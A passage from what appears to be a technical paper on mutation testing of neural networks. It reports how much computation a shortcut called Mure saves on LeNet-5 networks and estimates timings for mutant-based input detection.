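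An error of a few percent may not matter much for judging a test set, because TEASMA's predictions of the fault detection rate were typically off by 5 to 12 percentage points even with full mutation scores. Exact results matter more when testers need to know which inputs expose a particular mutant, for example to repair a network.

Mure saves less computation when mutations affect more neurons. With 1% of neurons mutated, it saved about 60 to 65% on LeNet-5 networks, and with 5% it still saved more than 20% on every network tested. The saving shrinks because a larger mutation is more likely to affect an early layer. In the standard LeNet-5 design, 22 of the 236 neurons are in the two convolutional layers, which do most of the computation. A mutation of three random neurons misses both layers 74% of the time, compared with 30% for a mutation of 12 neurons.

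The same shortcut could speed up the label change rate, because a detector can store the original network's layer outputs for a single input. It would help less with neuron switch, which Wang and colleagues apply to every layer. If the shortcut saved 44.54% of the time for activation inverse, running the average of 69 mutants would take as long as 38 full passes, or about 27 ms per digit. That would be about as long as the original DSA code takes, 11 times as long as the faster code, and 38 times as long as a confidence score.
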